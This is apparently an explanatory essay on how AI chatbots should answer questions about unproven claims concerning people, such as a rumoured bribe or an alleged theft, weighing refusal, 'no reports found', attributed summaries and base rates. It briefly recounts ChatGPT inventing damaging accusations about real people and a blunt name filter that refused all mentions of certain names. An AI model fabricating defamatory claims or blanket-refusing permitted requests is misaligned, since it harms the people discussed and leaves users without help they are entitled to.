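# How AI should answer questions about unsupported claims about people

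## The question and the four possible answers

An unsupported claim about a person is a factual claim for which no reliable source gives evidence, whether or not it is true. People ask AI chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude about such claims, such as whether a man committed a crime, an actress is ill, a mayor lied about a degree, or a colleague is having an affair. A plain "yes" would be baseless, and a plain "no" usually would be too, since a lack of evidence is rarely enough to disprove a claim. The system has to give some other answer, and its choice affects what the user believes and the person's reputation.

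In one invented case, a user asks whether a national minister took bribes. For months, anonymous social media accounts have claimed that a construction company paid the minister for a road contract, and an opposition activist's blog has repeated the claim. Nobody has published any documents, no newspaper or prosecutor has backed the claim, and the minister's office says it is false. In another invented case, a user asks whether a small-town music school dismissed a piano teacher for theft. Nothing about it appears online, and the user may have heard it from another parent. No reliable source supports either claim, but either could be true.

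### Four answers about the minister

The system can refuse to discuss whether the claim is true. For example, it might say, "I can't comment on whether a particular person has committed a crime. If you have information about corruption, the national anti-corruption office takes reports from the public."

In a no-reports answer, the system tells the user that it found no credible report supporting the claim: "I searched news coverage, published court decisions and the register of ministers' interests, and found no credible report that the minister took bribes. My search may have missed something, and some records are not public."

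An attributed summary gives the allegation, who made it, their grounds for it, and the accused person's reply: "Anonymous social media accounts and an opposition activist's blog allege that the minister took money from a construction company in return for a road contract. They have published no documents and named no witnesses. The minister's office calls the allegation false."

A base-rate answer gives the share of similar claims that turn out true, or the frequency of the conduct in some group: "I have no information about this minister in particular. Of the 200 people who have served as ministers here since 1990, courts have convicted 4 of taking bribes, and other cases may have gone undetected." (The minister and the figures are invented.) The figure depends on which group is used, called the reference class. The rate could be very different for all ministers since 1990, for ministers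 who award road contracts, and for politicians whom anonymous accounts accuse of bribery.

None of these answers asserts that the minister is guilty or innocent. The no-reports answer describes a search, the attributed summary describes what other people have written, the base-rate answer describes a group to which the minister belongs, and the refusal describes only what the system will not do. Every sentence in them can be accurate, and the user may still wrongly conclude, for instance, that the system refused because there is something to hide, or that a story must have some truth in it to be worth summarizing. Innuendo is wording that suggests a damaging claim without asserting it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its model Claude should behave, rules out creating false impressions, even through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading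 implicature (what a sentence suggests beyond its literal content).

A system can combine the four answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for ChatGPT's models, gives an example where a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved answer mentions reports of the buyer's interest, offers some possible reasons, and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI marks two other answers as violations, one for stating the motive as fact and the other for dismissing the whole matter as speculation. The approved answer is close to an attributed summary with a no-reports sentence at the end. But a wrong guess about a takeover does far less damage than a wrong guess about a bribe, so it is unclear how far the example applies to claims about people.

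Users also build the claim into the question, as in "why did the minister take the money?" OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists an August 2026 revision of the Model Spec that clarifies how models should handle "false or unsupported premises".

The system could give the same four answers about the piano teacher, but two of them would be odd. It could attribute the allegation only to the user, and it is hard to say which theft statistics would apply.

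### What "no evidence" can mean

Doctors have argued about the phrase "there is no evidence" for years. In *EBM's Six Dangerous Words* (2020), an essay on evidence-based medicine, R. Scott Braithwaite notes that there is no evidence that looking both ways before crossing a street reduces pedestrian deaths, if "evidence" means a formal test, because nobody has run one. Doctors also use the phrase for treatments that studies have proved useless and for treatments on which the studies are inconclusive. Braithwaite calls it "ambiguous while seeming precise" and wants doctors to tell patients which situation applies instead. Scott Alexander, in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty*, similarly complains that science communicators write "no evidence" both for plausible claims that nobody has checked yet and for lies that others have already debunked.

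With claims about people, the phrase covers at least five situations.

- Nobody has looked. No reporter or auditor has examined the road contract, and no outsider has asked why the piano teacher left.
- People looked and found nothing. Two newspapers went through the contract and the minister's declared assets and turned up no suspicious payment.
- Someone investigated and refuted the claim. An audit traced the money and showed that it went to a subcontractor, or the school confirmed that the teacher resigned to move house and that nothing was missing.
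- Evidence may exist but is private. The school's personnel file would settle the matter, and neither the user nor the AI can read it.
- The user has just made the claim up, as a test, as a joke, or to get a damaging paragraph to post.

Most of these situations look alike from the outside. Reporters who investigate a story and find nothing seldom publish an article about it, so a search often finds nothing whether or not anyone has investigated. A refutation is the situation most likely to leave a document behind, which makes the system's task easier because it can describe the refutation.

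Automated fact-checking runs into the same problem. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that writes out a language model's encyclopedic knowledge and checks it claim by claim, has an AI judge choose between "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". The judge may choose "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim, for example a founding date of 1920 where the claim has 1850. Without that rule, a naive judge treats a claim as refuted when the evidence simply doesn't mention it, which wrongly raises the count of false claims. Given the rumour about the minister, a judge under this rule should return "insufficient", which is correct but coarse, because it covers every item on the list except the refuted claim. The user has some reason to doubt the story if two newspapers have searched and found nothing, but not if nobody has looked. How strong that reason is depends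 on how likely a report would have been if the story were true.

English schools use more precise terms for allegations that an adult has harmed a child. The *KCSIE part 4 research report*, on the national guidance for schools, lists five possible outcomes: substantiated, unsubstantiated, unfounded, false and malicious. Norfolk LSCB (2021), a local child-safeguarding board, defines an unsubstantiated allegation as one that the available evidence can neither prove nor disprove, so the term implies neither guilt nor innocence. "Unfounded" means that no evidence or proper basis supports the allegation. Tower Hamlets Council's *Outcomes* page reserves "false" for cases where there is enough evidence to disprove the allegation, and "malicious" for cases where someone also set out to deceive.

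All five words describe the result of an inquiry. Nobody has investigated the minister or the piano teacher, so a system that calls either claim "unfounded" risks implying a finding that nobody has made. This mistake is easy to make because people use these words more loosely in everyday speech.

### Rumours and formal accusations

Unlike a rumour, which spreads without anyone having to answer for it, a formal accusation has an author, a date and specific terms that the accused can respond to. Examples include a prosecutor's charge, a former colleague's lawsuit and a parent's signed complaint.

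If a prosecutor had charged the minister and the minister had pleaded not guilty, the charge would be a fact on the court's record, even though whether the minister took bribes would still be an open question. A bare no-reports answer would then mislead the user badly, and an attributed summary would be ordinary court reporting. The minister's denial of the rumour does not have this effect, because it shows little more than that the minister's office has heard the story. Even so, a sentence like "the minister denies taking bribes", on its own, reads as though someone with authority had made a charge.

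The piano teacher's case could fall in between. The school may hold a signed and dated complaint that only the school, the complainant and the teacher know about. Anyone else who heard about it could not tell it from gossip.

### Basic concepts

A public figure is someone whose office, fame or part in public affairs gives strangers a reason to discuss their conduct. Everyone else is a private person, including the piano teacher, however well known in town. The distinction matters in the law of defamation, which deals with false statements that damage someone's reputation, and AI companies use a version of it too. OpenAI tells its models not to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online. For public figures, it allows information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm if disclosed. For example, the model may give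 an official's office telephone number but should withhold the personal one. A minister therefore keeps some privacy, and a question about the minister's health differs from one about bribes. The rule seems to be written for true information, and it does not settle whether an allegation that may well be false counts as sensitive information.

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about eighty of every hundred statements it makes with 80% confidence should be true. Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. OpenAI wants its models to express doubt in ordinary words such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", and to give percentages only when someone asks. That default is about a model's confidence in its own answer, so it does not obviously rule out giving a base rate, which is a fact about a group. But a user could easily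 confuse the two and read "4 of 200" as the system's estimate that this minister is 2% likely to be corrupt.

Abstention means that a model withholds a definite answer because its evidence is insufficient. OpenAI ranks giving no answer below a hedged right answer and above a hedged wrong one. An abstention can look just like a refusal, but a model may refuse under a rule about privacy or crime even when it has enough evidence to answer. "I can't comment" therefore leaves the user wondering whether the system has relevant information. Anthropic lets Claude decline without giving reasons, provided it is open about the fact that it is declining. The company treats a deliberately vague answer, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty.

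Training leaves a model with a compressed and imperfect record of a huge body of text, up to a cutoff date, and the model cannot reread that text. With a search tool, it can fetch current pages, read them and link to them. *System Prompts* (2026), where Anthropic publishes the standing instructions it gives to Claude in its apps, puts Claude Opus 4.7's reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of January 2026. Under those instructions, if search is off, the model should neither agree with nor deny claims about later events, and should point the user to web search.

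If the rumour about the minister began after the cutoff, a model working from memory has no trace of it. The no-reports answer, "I found no credible reports", would then be literally true even though the model never searched. A contributor to IASE's *Statisticians React to the News*, a site for statistics teachers, objects to politicians' use of "there is no evidence that" for much the same reason, because the phrase implies that somebody has looked, and with adequate methods. Even an actual search can miss a report that exists. The probability that it finds such a report is the system's search recall.

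### Who has a stake

The user usually has a decision to make. A voter wants to know whether to support the minister's party, and a parent wants to know whether to send a child to the piano teacher. Both are worse off if the system talks them out of a true claim or leaves them believing a false one.

The person spoken about takes no part in the conversation and will probably never learn that it happened. The minister at least has a press office, lawyers and a public platform to reply from, but the piano teacher could lose half a dozen pupils in a term without finding out why. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not break the safety codes that protect other people.

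The answer also affects the public, who read what users pass on. One error OpenAI worries about is a model sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which social media may then amplify. The public has an interest in not being misled, but it also needs to hear about ministers who really do take bribes. People often see only a screenshot of part of an answer, without the user's question or the sentence about what the search may have missed.

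## The case for refusing to answer

An AI system should refuse to answer some questions even when it could answer them correctly, because refusing protects the people they are about.

Suppose a user asks whether an actress has cancer. If she does, a "yes" reveals something she has chosen to keep private. If she doesn't, a truthful "no" still causes a problem, because a system that says "no" about healthy people has to say something else about ill ones, and users will learn what the other answer means. In *The Emperor has no clothes!*, Baines gives a similar example from British freedom-of-information law, in which a stranger asks a hospital whether it holds a list of Baines's embarrassing ailments. Confirming or denying that it holds the list would tell the stranger something private, so the hospital can refuse to do either.

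Saying that there are no credible reports is little better for questions like these. "I found no credible reports that the footballer is gay" makes being gay sound like an accusation that needs evidence, and it suggests that the system would share such reports if it found any.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI gives the rule against sharing private or sensitive information the highest level of authority, called root, so neither users nor developers who build products on its models can switch it off. Read literally, the rule's exception for public figures does not cover a bribery rumour, however widely it has spread, because repeating the rumour is likely to cause harm. But OpenAI also treats needless refusals as violations. For example, when a user asks for a mayor's phone number and email address, the model may not reply that it can't share private information "even if they're public figures".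 The rule clearly supports refusing questions about the actress's health, but it is a much weaker reason for refusing to discuss a minister's honesty in office.

Another reason to protect private people is that they have no good way to reply. *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986), U.S. Department of Justice guidance for agencies that receive requests for investigative files on named people, quotes a court's worry about people "having to defend their conduct in the public forum" without the procedural protections of a criminal trial. The piano teacher may never learn that anyone asked, and so has even less chance to reply.

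### Repeating a rumour spreads it

Journalists have long argued about whether to report falsehoods at all. In *The Oxygen of Amplification* (Phillips, 2018), 50 people with close knowledge of the news media described covering internet trolls, conspiracy theories and extremists around the 2016 US election. Phillips lists the harms of coverage, including more harassment, more visibility for the people behind a falsehood, and more credibility for the falsehood itself, even when the coverage is critical.

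One of the people Phillips interviewed proposed four tests for stories about false information. Has the story passed a "tipping point" by spreading beyond the community where it began? Would the public learn something from a debunking? Could people do anything about it? Is dislodging the falsehood in some places worth the risk of entrenching it in others? If the answer is no every time, reporters should leave the story alone for now. The rumour about the piano teacher fails the first test, since it has not spread beyond a circle of parents, and it mostly fails the others. The minister's case is harder to judge, because anonymous accounts have pushed the story for months but only one activist's blog has picked it up.

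Careful wording can be lost when it is republished. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes how agitators spread a false claim about a gunman's political allegiance after a mass shooting in a small Texas town. Newsweek's headline attributed the claim to far-right media, but search engines cut the headline short, so people saw the accusation without the attribution.

Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot usually answers one person, who has already heard the rumour. The argument about amplification is therefore weaker when a user asks "did the minister take bribes from the construction company?" than when a user asks what there is to know about the minister, because in the second case the system would be introducing the story. The argument is also stronger when many people ask, since a system that gives ten thousand people the same summary of a rumour is doing something close to publishing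 it.

Donovan and boyd, in *Stop the Presses?*, use the term "strategic silence" for editors' decisions to leave something out for the public good. Their two cases are suicide and white violence, where careless coverage can harm the public. As a general policy, they argue for "strategic amplification" rather than silence, with news organizations and platforms taking responsibility for what they spread and how. Silence by the press also achieves less than it once did. In *Weirder Oxygen and Weirder Amplification* (2024), Phillips observes that millions of people now get their information from social platforms, whatever journalists cover. Some outlets stopped reporting a leading politician's wildest falsehoods, which may have slowed their spread but also left many people unaware that the claims were circulating.

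### The names ChatGPT could not produce

In late 2024, users found that when certain names came up, ChatGPT stopped partway through its answer, displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output and listed five names that still triggered it. OpenAI probably added the filter in response to complaints that ChatGPT had made up damaging statements about people. In 2023, an Australian mayor had threatened to sue over one, and OpenAI had agreed to filter out the false statements. In The New York Times's *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024), an OpenAI spokesman said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy.

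This was crude protection because it blocked every mention of a name. A teacher with a pupil of the same name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Someone could also halt another user's session by hiding a blocked name in an image. OpenAI's software for developers had no such block, so the same question could still get an answer there. A law professor on the list, about whom ChatGPT had invented an accusation, complained to The New York Times of being "effectively erased by the program after the error was raised".

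The filter also drew attention to the people it covered. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) reported that Mayer's name was not especially well known until ChatGPT refused to produce it. According to The Independent, users guessed that someone had used European data protection law to have the name removed. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

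These filters are an extreme case, and a model that politely declines one question and gives a reason would cause much less trouble. But the guessing is a problem whenever users can't explain a refusal.

### Refusal as an agenda

One objection to refusing comes from the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec. Under the heading "No topic is off limits", it describes refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as "itself a form of agenda", because refusing implicitly endorses the status quo. If a user asks about the Tiananmen Square massacre, it counts both "that's beyond my current scope" and a pleasant paragraph about the square's architecture and cultural importance as violations.

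A defender of refusal can fairly reply that, for private people, there are reasons not to discuss someone like the piano teacher other than the topic being sensitive or controversial, and the passage forbids avoiding a topic *solely* on those grounds. The passage is also only a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the Model Spec, so the privacy rule overrides it when the two conflict.

The reply works less well in the minister's case. Voters are supposed to judge ministers, and this one stays in office by default. A system that refuses all questions about corruption helps politicians who have taken bribes more than those who haven't, even though it treats every party alike.

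### Sending the user to worse sources

A user who gets a refusal may look elsewhere. Golebiewski and boyd use the term "data void" for a search term on which little or no good material exists. Search engines were built to return something, so poor material rises to the top. In their example, someone with a new website and a little knowledge of search rankings could easily reach the first page of results for a Texas town of about 500 people. Users went past that page in fewer than 3% of Bing queries. *How to detect information voids using longitudinal data from social media*, which includes a case study of COVID-19 vaccines, found that such gaps go together with less credible content and more misinformation.

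For most people, a search for their name plus "theft" or "affair" is a data void. If one angry parent wrote a page about the piano teacher, it could well be the first result. In the minister's case, a search for the road contract would already lead to the activist's blog. Golebiewski and boyd think removing bad material does little good on its own, because new bad material replaces it, and they want people to publish something better. Phillips's interviewees similarly feared that if they stayed silent, worse information would take the place of their reporting.

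One reply is that a refusal can direct the user to someone who would know, such as the anti-corruption office or the head of the music school, and that may be better than anything on the web. Another is that an AI that does answer may be drawing on the same data void. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that search engines at the time never told people "there is not enough information here". An AI system can tell them, which is a good reason to prefer a no-reports answer to a refusal, provided that the model can recognize a data void. Benchmarks of abstention try to measure that ability.

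### What a refusal reveals

A refusal can hurt the person it is meant to protect by suggesting that they have something to hide. The strength of that suggestion depends on how often the system refuses when a claim is true compared with when it is false.

Suppose users ask about 1,000 claims, of which 5% are true, and the model refuses 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false. (These figures are invented.)

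| | Claim true | Claim false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 45 | 285 | 330 |
| Model answers | 5 | 665 | 670 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The claim is true in 45 of the 330 refused cases, so a user who started at 5% should raise their estimate to about 14% on seeing a refusal. The odds triple, from 1:19 to 3:19, because the model refuses three times as often when the claim is true. For a given starting estimate, only this ratio determines how far the user should move. Refusal rates of 9% for true claims and 3% for false ones would have the same effect, and a rate of 60% for both would have none. If the model refused every true claim but only 1% of false ones, a refusal should move the user from 5% to 84%.

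Such a gap can arise without anyone intending it. A model might answer that it found no reports when its search finds nothing, but refuse to answer when the search turns up something alarming. Searches probably turn up alarming material more often when a claim is true, so the refusals would cluster on true claims, even though this approach seems cautious.

For decades, government agencies have replied that they can "neither confirm nor deny" that a file exists when even admitting it would reveal something. The U.S. Department of Justice explains that agencies must use this reply consistently, because if an agency tells nine people that it has no records and tells the tenth that it can neither confirm nor deny, the tenth knows that there is a file. *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, guidance from Britain's information regulator, the ICO, therefore lets authorities give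 this reply even when they hold nothing. The regulator warns in *Can we use this exemption to neither confirm nor deny* that an authority that gives the reply only when it holds something will reveal that pattern over time. A chatbot user could find the same pattern in minutes by asking one question about ten ministers and comparing the replies.

A uniform refusal rule can still allow some questions. It can depend on things the user already knows, such as whether the question is about health or whether the person holds public office, but it must not depend on what the system has found. The Justice Department at first required agencies to check the files before refusing, but its *FOIA Counselor Questions & Answers* told them that a 1989 Supreme Court decision compelled a change. An agency that refuses without looking can't reveal what is in the file. A chatbot could likewise decide whether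 to refuse before it searches, though its training may already have linked some names with scandal. Developers could avoid that problem by hiding the name from the part of the system that decides.

Even then, users have to believe that the refusal is uniform. People puzzled by ChatGPT's blocked names didn't know the rule, so they made up their own. In a letter quoted in *Greenspan vs USA* (2025), the FBI calls its reply standard and adds that it "should not be taken to mean that records do, or do not, exist". A chatbot could similarly add, "I give this answer to everyone who asks about a private person's health, whatever the truth is." Experiments on innuendo suggest that some readers might not believe this.

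### What uniform refusal costs

In the example above, the model could make its refusals uniform by refusing 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true. It would then answer 100 questions instead of 670, and all 570 lost answers would be about false claims. In many of those cases, the model could have told the user that it found no credible reports, which would have helped a falsely accused person. The model could instead refuse 30% of the time in both cases. It would still answer as many questions about false claims as before, but it would discuss 35 true claims instead of 5. Discussing more true claims is good if they are about bribery, but if they are about cancer, it causes the harm that the privacy rule is meant to prevent.

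Some exceptions do little harm. The Justice Department does not allow the reply once the government has officially confirmed an investigation, usually by prosecuting someone, and it sees a strong public interest in releasing final findings of misconduct by senior officials. A chatbot could likewise report any public conviction. If a fifth of the true claims in the example had ended in a conviction, and the system refused to discuss every other claim, true or false, a refusal should lower the user's estimate that the claim is true from 5% to about 4%.

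The department's guidance does support refusing requests for files that would reveal uncharged crimes by governors and judges. But those files are secret, and an AI system mostly has what other people have already published. If it refuses to discuss the minister, a determined user can find most of the same information elsewhere, and a user who doesn't look further won't learn that the story rests on anonymous accounts. In the piano teacher's case, the system has nothing to withhold, and the parent can ask the school.

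## The case for saying that no credible reports were found

A user who is told that no credible reports were found learns that the system looked and found nobody with evidence for the claim, which a refusal would not reveal. That may be the most useful information a voter can get when deciding what to think of the minister. The system can also say it without knowing whether the minister took bribes, because the statement only describes what the search found.

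Fact-checkers, who publish verdicts on claims in the news and on social media, often face the same problem. Their readers want to know what to make of a claim that the fact-checkers can neither support nor disprove.

### Who has to prove the claim

The argument starts from the burden of proof, the principle that whoever makes a claim has to supply the evidence for it. People who say that a construction company paid the minister should be able to produce a bank record, a message or a witness. The minister can't prove that no bribe ever changed hands, because that would mean opening every bank account, explaining every cash payment and doing the same for relatives and friends, and a sceptic could still suspect a hidden account. If accusations stood until the accused disproved them, anyone could ruin a person's reputation with an invented accusation.

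The burden of proof decides which side loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question, but it doesn't make the claim false. Some people who make true accusations can't prove them, such as a junior official who overheard a conversation about the road contract. Suppose again that 5% of 1,000 unsupported claims are true. A system that always answered "that's false" would be wrong 50 times, while "I found no credible report" could be accurate all 1,000 times. But that answer tells the user very little unless a true claim would probably have led to a report.

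The burden of proof also falls on the person who made the claim, who is usually not the user. A parent who asks about the piano teacher is trying to find something out, and replying "You have no evidence for that" would treat the question as an accusation.

### The verdicts fact-checkers give

FactCheckNI, a fact-checking organization in Northern Ireland, at first gave no verdicts but published a short summary with each article and let readers draw their own conclusions. After researchers asked it to sort its results into categories, it adopted a scale from "accurate" to "inaccurate", with "unsubstantiated" for claims it has too little information to confirm or rebut.

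Poynter (2020), an American journalism institute, defends verdicts of this kind. It argues that when fact-checkers doubt a claim, they should warn the public and ask people not to share it, even if they can't show that it is false. Calling the claim false without proof would weaken their credibility, however absurd the claim looks. In one example, British Twitter accounts claimed that suicides had risen by 200% during the COVID-19 lockdown. FactCheckNI could not deny this, but it could say that no public data supported it. Such verdicts were still rare. In a shared database of more than 7,800 fact-checks about COVID-19 from 99 organizations, Poynter counted at least 107 "no evidence" verdicts, a third of them from the previous two months.

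Three other lists show that organizations differ in what they call an unsupported claim. They are *Verdicts*, from the Australian news agency AAP's FactCheck; *Fact Check*, from the Californian news site Voice of San Diego; and Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, which covers posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads and was last updated in May 2024.

| Organization | Closest verdict | Meaning |
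|---|---|---|
| AAP FactCheck | Unproven | There is not enough evidence to determine whether the claim is accurate |
| FactCheckNI | Unsubstantiated | There is too little information to confirm or rebut the claim |
| Voice of San Diego | Unfounded | There is too little evidence to back up the statement |
| Meta | False | The content has no basis in fact |

Voice of San Diego uses "unfounded" for statements that evidence can neither confirm nor disprove. English schools use "unsubstantiated" for something close to that, and "unfounded" for a harsher finding. A reader who knows one scheme could easily misread a verdict from the other, so an AI system does better to describe the state of the evidence in a full sentence than to borrow a label.

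Meta's list has no rating for unproven claims. Its examples of content with no basis in fact include an accusation, made without evidence, that government insiders were behind a terror attack. That applies the burden of proof very strictly, since the accuser's failure to produce evidence counts towards a verdict of "false". But Meta puts this example under conspiracy theories with implausible conclusions, and it is plausible that a minister would take a bribe. A fact-checker using Meta's list would have to interpret the definition loosely to rate a post about the minister, or else leave it unrated, whereas AAP's "unproven" rating fits the rumour.

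Snopes, an American fact-checking site, says in *Fact Check Ratings* that a rating applies only to the specific wording of the claim it has checked. "Did the construction company pay the minister for the road contract?" is a narrower question than "Is the minister corrupt?", so a search that finds nothing on the first doesn't answer the second.

### The dispute over "no evidence"

Many fact-checkers and reporters simply write "there is no evidence". Scott Alexander, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, complains that the phrase lumps unchecked claims together with debunked ones, and Poynter's examples support him. One fact-checker wrote that there was no evidence for the conspiracy theory that American hospital laboratories had faked positive COVID-19 tests. Another gave a "no evidence" verdict on whether llama antibodies would help to slow the virus, which scientists in Belgium were seriously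 investigating.

Alexander gives a more striking case in Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*. The Financial Times had used the phrase "no evidence" in an article about whether a new COVID-19 variant was less lethal. According to Alexander, this meant only that one study had failed to reject the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no difference. Forecasters on the site Metaculus thought throughout that the variant was probably less lethal. Their consensus estimate of the probability fell from 72% to 63% when the study came out, and later rose to 80%.

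The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and treats the phrase as a sign of bad faith. He argues that people in authority use it to treat "nobody has proved this in a formal study" as if it meant "this is false". In his view, they apply the standards of a criminal court, where only some kinds of evidence count, to questions that a sensible person would settle by weighing everything they know. He accepts those standards in court because wrongly imprisoning someone is much worse than letting a guilty person go free.

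Claims about people are more like court cases than claims about viruses are, because a mistake hurts a particular person. This is a good reason for the system to be strict about what it asserts, but a much weaker reason for users to be equally strict about what they suspect. A voter can reasonably vote against a minister they think is 30% likely to be corrupt, although no court should convict on that basis. When the system says "There is no evidence", it blurs these two standards by implying that users shouldn't suspect what it can't assert.

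A defender of the no-reports answer can accept nearly all of this criticism, because the problem is the bare phrase "there is no evidence." Nobody is in a position to make that claim, since it covers everything that exists anywhere. A system can instead say "I searched these places and found no report," which describes what it did and leaves much less room for the inference that Mowshowitz objects to. Writing "no evidence either way" also helps, because it rules out the reading that someone has refuted the claim, but it doesn't tell the user whether anyone has looked.

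The defence doesn't cover claims that someone has refuted. In The Media Leader's *This is the most commonly found phrase in media right now*, the columnist Raymond Snoddy calls phrases like "without evidence" a small step forward from reporting politicians' falsehoods unchallenged, but a cop-out when a reporter could show that the statement is wrong. The column also gives a better example, in which the BBC corrected a claim on one of its podcasts that Britain loses 30 times as much to tax fraud as to benefit fraud. The BBC acknowledged that the claim came "without evidence" and gave figures of £5.5 billion for tax evasion and £6.4 billion for benefit fraud. The figures, much more than the phrase, showed that the claim was wrong. Likewise, if an audit had traced the money from the road contract to a subcontractor, the system should lead with the audit rather than with "I found no credible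 reports".

### The parts of a good answer

An AI system that answers "no credible reports were found" also needs to say where and when it searched, what it would have accepted as credible, and what the result implies, because the phrase alone doesn't include this information.

The system should name the kinds of source it searched, because "I searched the web" gives the user almost no information about where it looked. It should pick sources in which the evidence could have appeared, since listing any others makes the search look stronger than it was. The sample answer about the minister near the start of this report mentions the register of ministers' interests, but ministers fill in that register themselves, and one who took bribes would be unlikely to declare them. Published court decisions are better, though they would show a conviction and not an investigation still under way.

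Links let the user check the search. Fact-checkers accept a similar requirement for claims about themselves. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) assesses them against a code of principles, and in one assessment it asked the applicant to explain where on its website it sets out its legal status and to link to the page (IFCN, 2020).

The date matters because evidence can turn up later. Soon after introducing its "unfounded" ruling, Voice of San Diego raised the question of what happens "when evidence finally materializes". If the system calls the claim about the minister unfounded in March and a prosecutor brings charges in June, the March answer looks like a mistake, and people may take it for a cover-up. The statement "As of 3 March, I found no credible report" is still true in June. An AI system can also search again each time someone asks, which a fact-checker with a published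 article can't easily do. But a new search doesn't update screenshots of old answers, which people may share for years, so the date should be in the same sentence as the result.

"Credible" is the word most open to abuse. A system could find forty posts about the minister, dismiss them all and truthfully report that it found nothing credible. A user who had seen several of those posts would have good reason to distrust the answer. It is better for the system to say what it set aside and why. One reasonable test is whether the source shows where its information came from, for example by publishing a document, naming a witness or describing its own reporting. The anonymous accounts fail that test. The activist's blog only repeats them, and repetition adds no evidence, however many copies there are. The system should also apply the same test to every party, since accepting an activist's word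 against one government but not against another would be taking sides.

Systems are most likely to use a stock phrase for the last part, which explains what the result implies. "This doesn't mean that it didn't happen" is true of almost everything, and at the end of an answer about a named person it can sound like a hint that the claim is true. "So the claim is probably false" is unjustified when nobody was likely to report the matter anyway. The user needs a reason specific to the case. National newspapers watch ministers closely and would want this story, so the lack of reports is some evidence against the claim about the minister. It is almost no evidence against the claim about the piano teacher, because no newspaper watches music schools.

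### Rewriting the bare sentence

For the minister, the bare version is "There is no evidence that the minister took bribes." A fuller version might read:

> I searched the national newspapers and published court decisions on 3 March and found no credible report that the minister took bribes. I found anonymous posts making the claim and a blog repeating them, but neither offers a document or a witness. Newspapers here follow ministers closely, so the lack of reports counts somewhat against the story. I can't see bank records or investigations that are still secret.

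This answer is much longer than the bare version. A system could shorten it by cutting the last sentence or moving the list of sources into links. It should keep the sentence about the posts, because without it the user can't tell whether the system missed the rumour or considered it and found it unsupported. That sentence brings the answer close to an attributed summary, but the answer still starts with the result of the search and gives only as much of the allegation as the user needs to understand that result.

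For the piano teacher, the bare version is "There is no evidence that the teacher stole anything." It sounds reassuring, but the system has no grounds for reassurance, and the sentence puts the teacher next to the word "stole". A better version might read:

> I searched the web and the local newspaper's site today and found nothing about why this teacher left. You can conclude very little from that either way, because schools rarely publish such things. The school is the best place to ask.

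This version never mentions theft. The parent already knows what they asked, and anyone who sees only a screenshot of the answer learns nothing damaging about the teacher. For the same reason, the system shouldn't volunteer that it found "no credible reports of theft" when asked a general question about the teacher.

If the system has no search tool, neither version is honest. It should say instead that it knows of no such report from its training, that it hasn't searched, and that its information stops at a certain date.

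### Questions that assume the claim is true

Users ask questions such as why the minister took the money, but they also ask for help with tasks that assume a claim is true, such as writing a letter to warn other parents about the piano teacher who stole from the school. These tasks are harder to handle well than the questions. Models that correct a false premise when a user asks about it directly often fail to correct it when it is part of a routine task.

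On 18 August 2026, OpenAI clarified its Model Spec's guidance on "false or unsupported premises". The two kinds of premise call for different replies. Suppose a user asks why a minister took money. If an audit has cleared the minister, the premise is false and the model should say so. If there is no evidence either way, calling the premise false would replace one unsupported claim with another. The model could instead say, "I haven't found any credible report that the minister took money, so I can't tell you why it happened."

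A newer edition followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganization of the guidance around five core values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". Under that standard, a model that never searched could not answer "I found no reports". Another value, care, includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected, such as the piano teacher.

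It is doubtful that this settles much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz's main new complaint is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. A plausible, months-old rumour about a minister is a difficult case. The document also describes OpenAI's aims, which may differ from what its models do. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in an October 2025 edition that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. That edition did suggest ways to reduce the harm from inaccurate and damaging statements about people, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves.

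Adding a note to the end of the letter about the piano teacher, saying that the model found no supporting reports, is not enough, because the parent can delete the note and send the rest to every family at the school. The model should raise the problem before it drafts anything, and it could offer to draft a letter to the head of the school instead, asking whether there is anything parents ought to know.

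## The case for summarizing what is being said

Someone who asks whether a minister took bribes has probably heard the rumour already, but is less likely to know who started it, what that person based it on, or how the minister has replied. An AI system can often find these things out even when it can't find out whether the rumour is true, and it can report them in an attributed summary.

On the social network X, users can reply to a post by asking the platform's AI, Grok, whether it is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. These users were all replying to posts, so they had already seen the claims they asked about. In a private chat there is no post, and an open question such as "Has my new neighbour ever done anything wrong?" may come from someone who has heard no claim about the neighbour.

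A user who knows where a rumour began can ask how its author could know. An accountant at the construction company might have seen a payment, but an anonymous account may have seen nothing. A summary also includes the minister's denial, which the user would not get from a refusal or from being told only that there are no reports. OpenAI counts it as "lying by omission" when a model deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. A voter who assumed that the bribery story came from an auditor would surely reconsider it after learning that it came from anonymous accounts.

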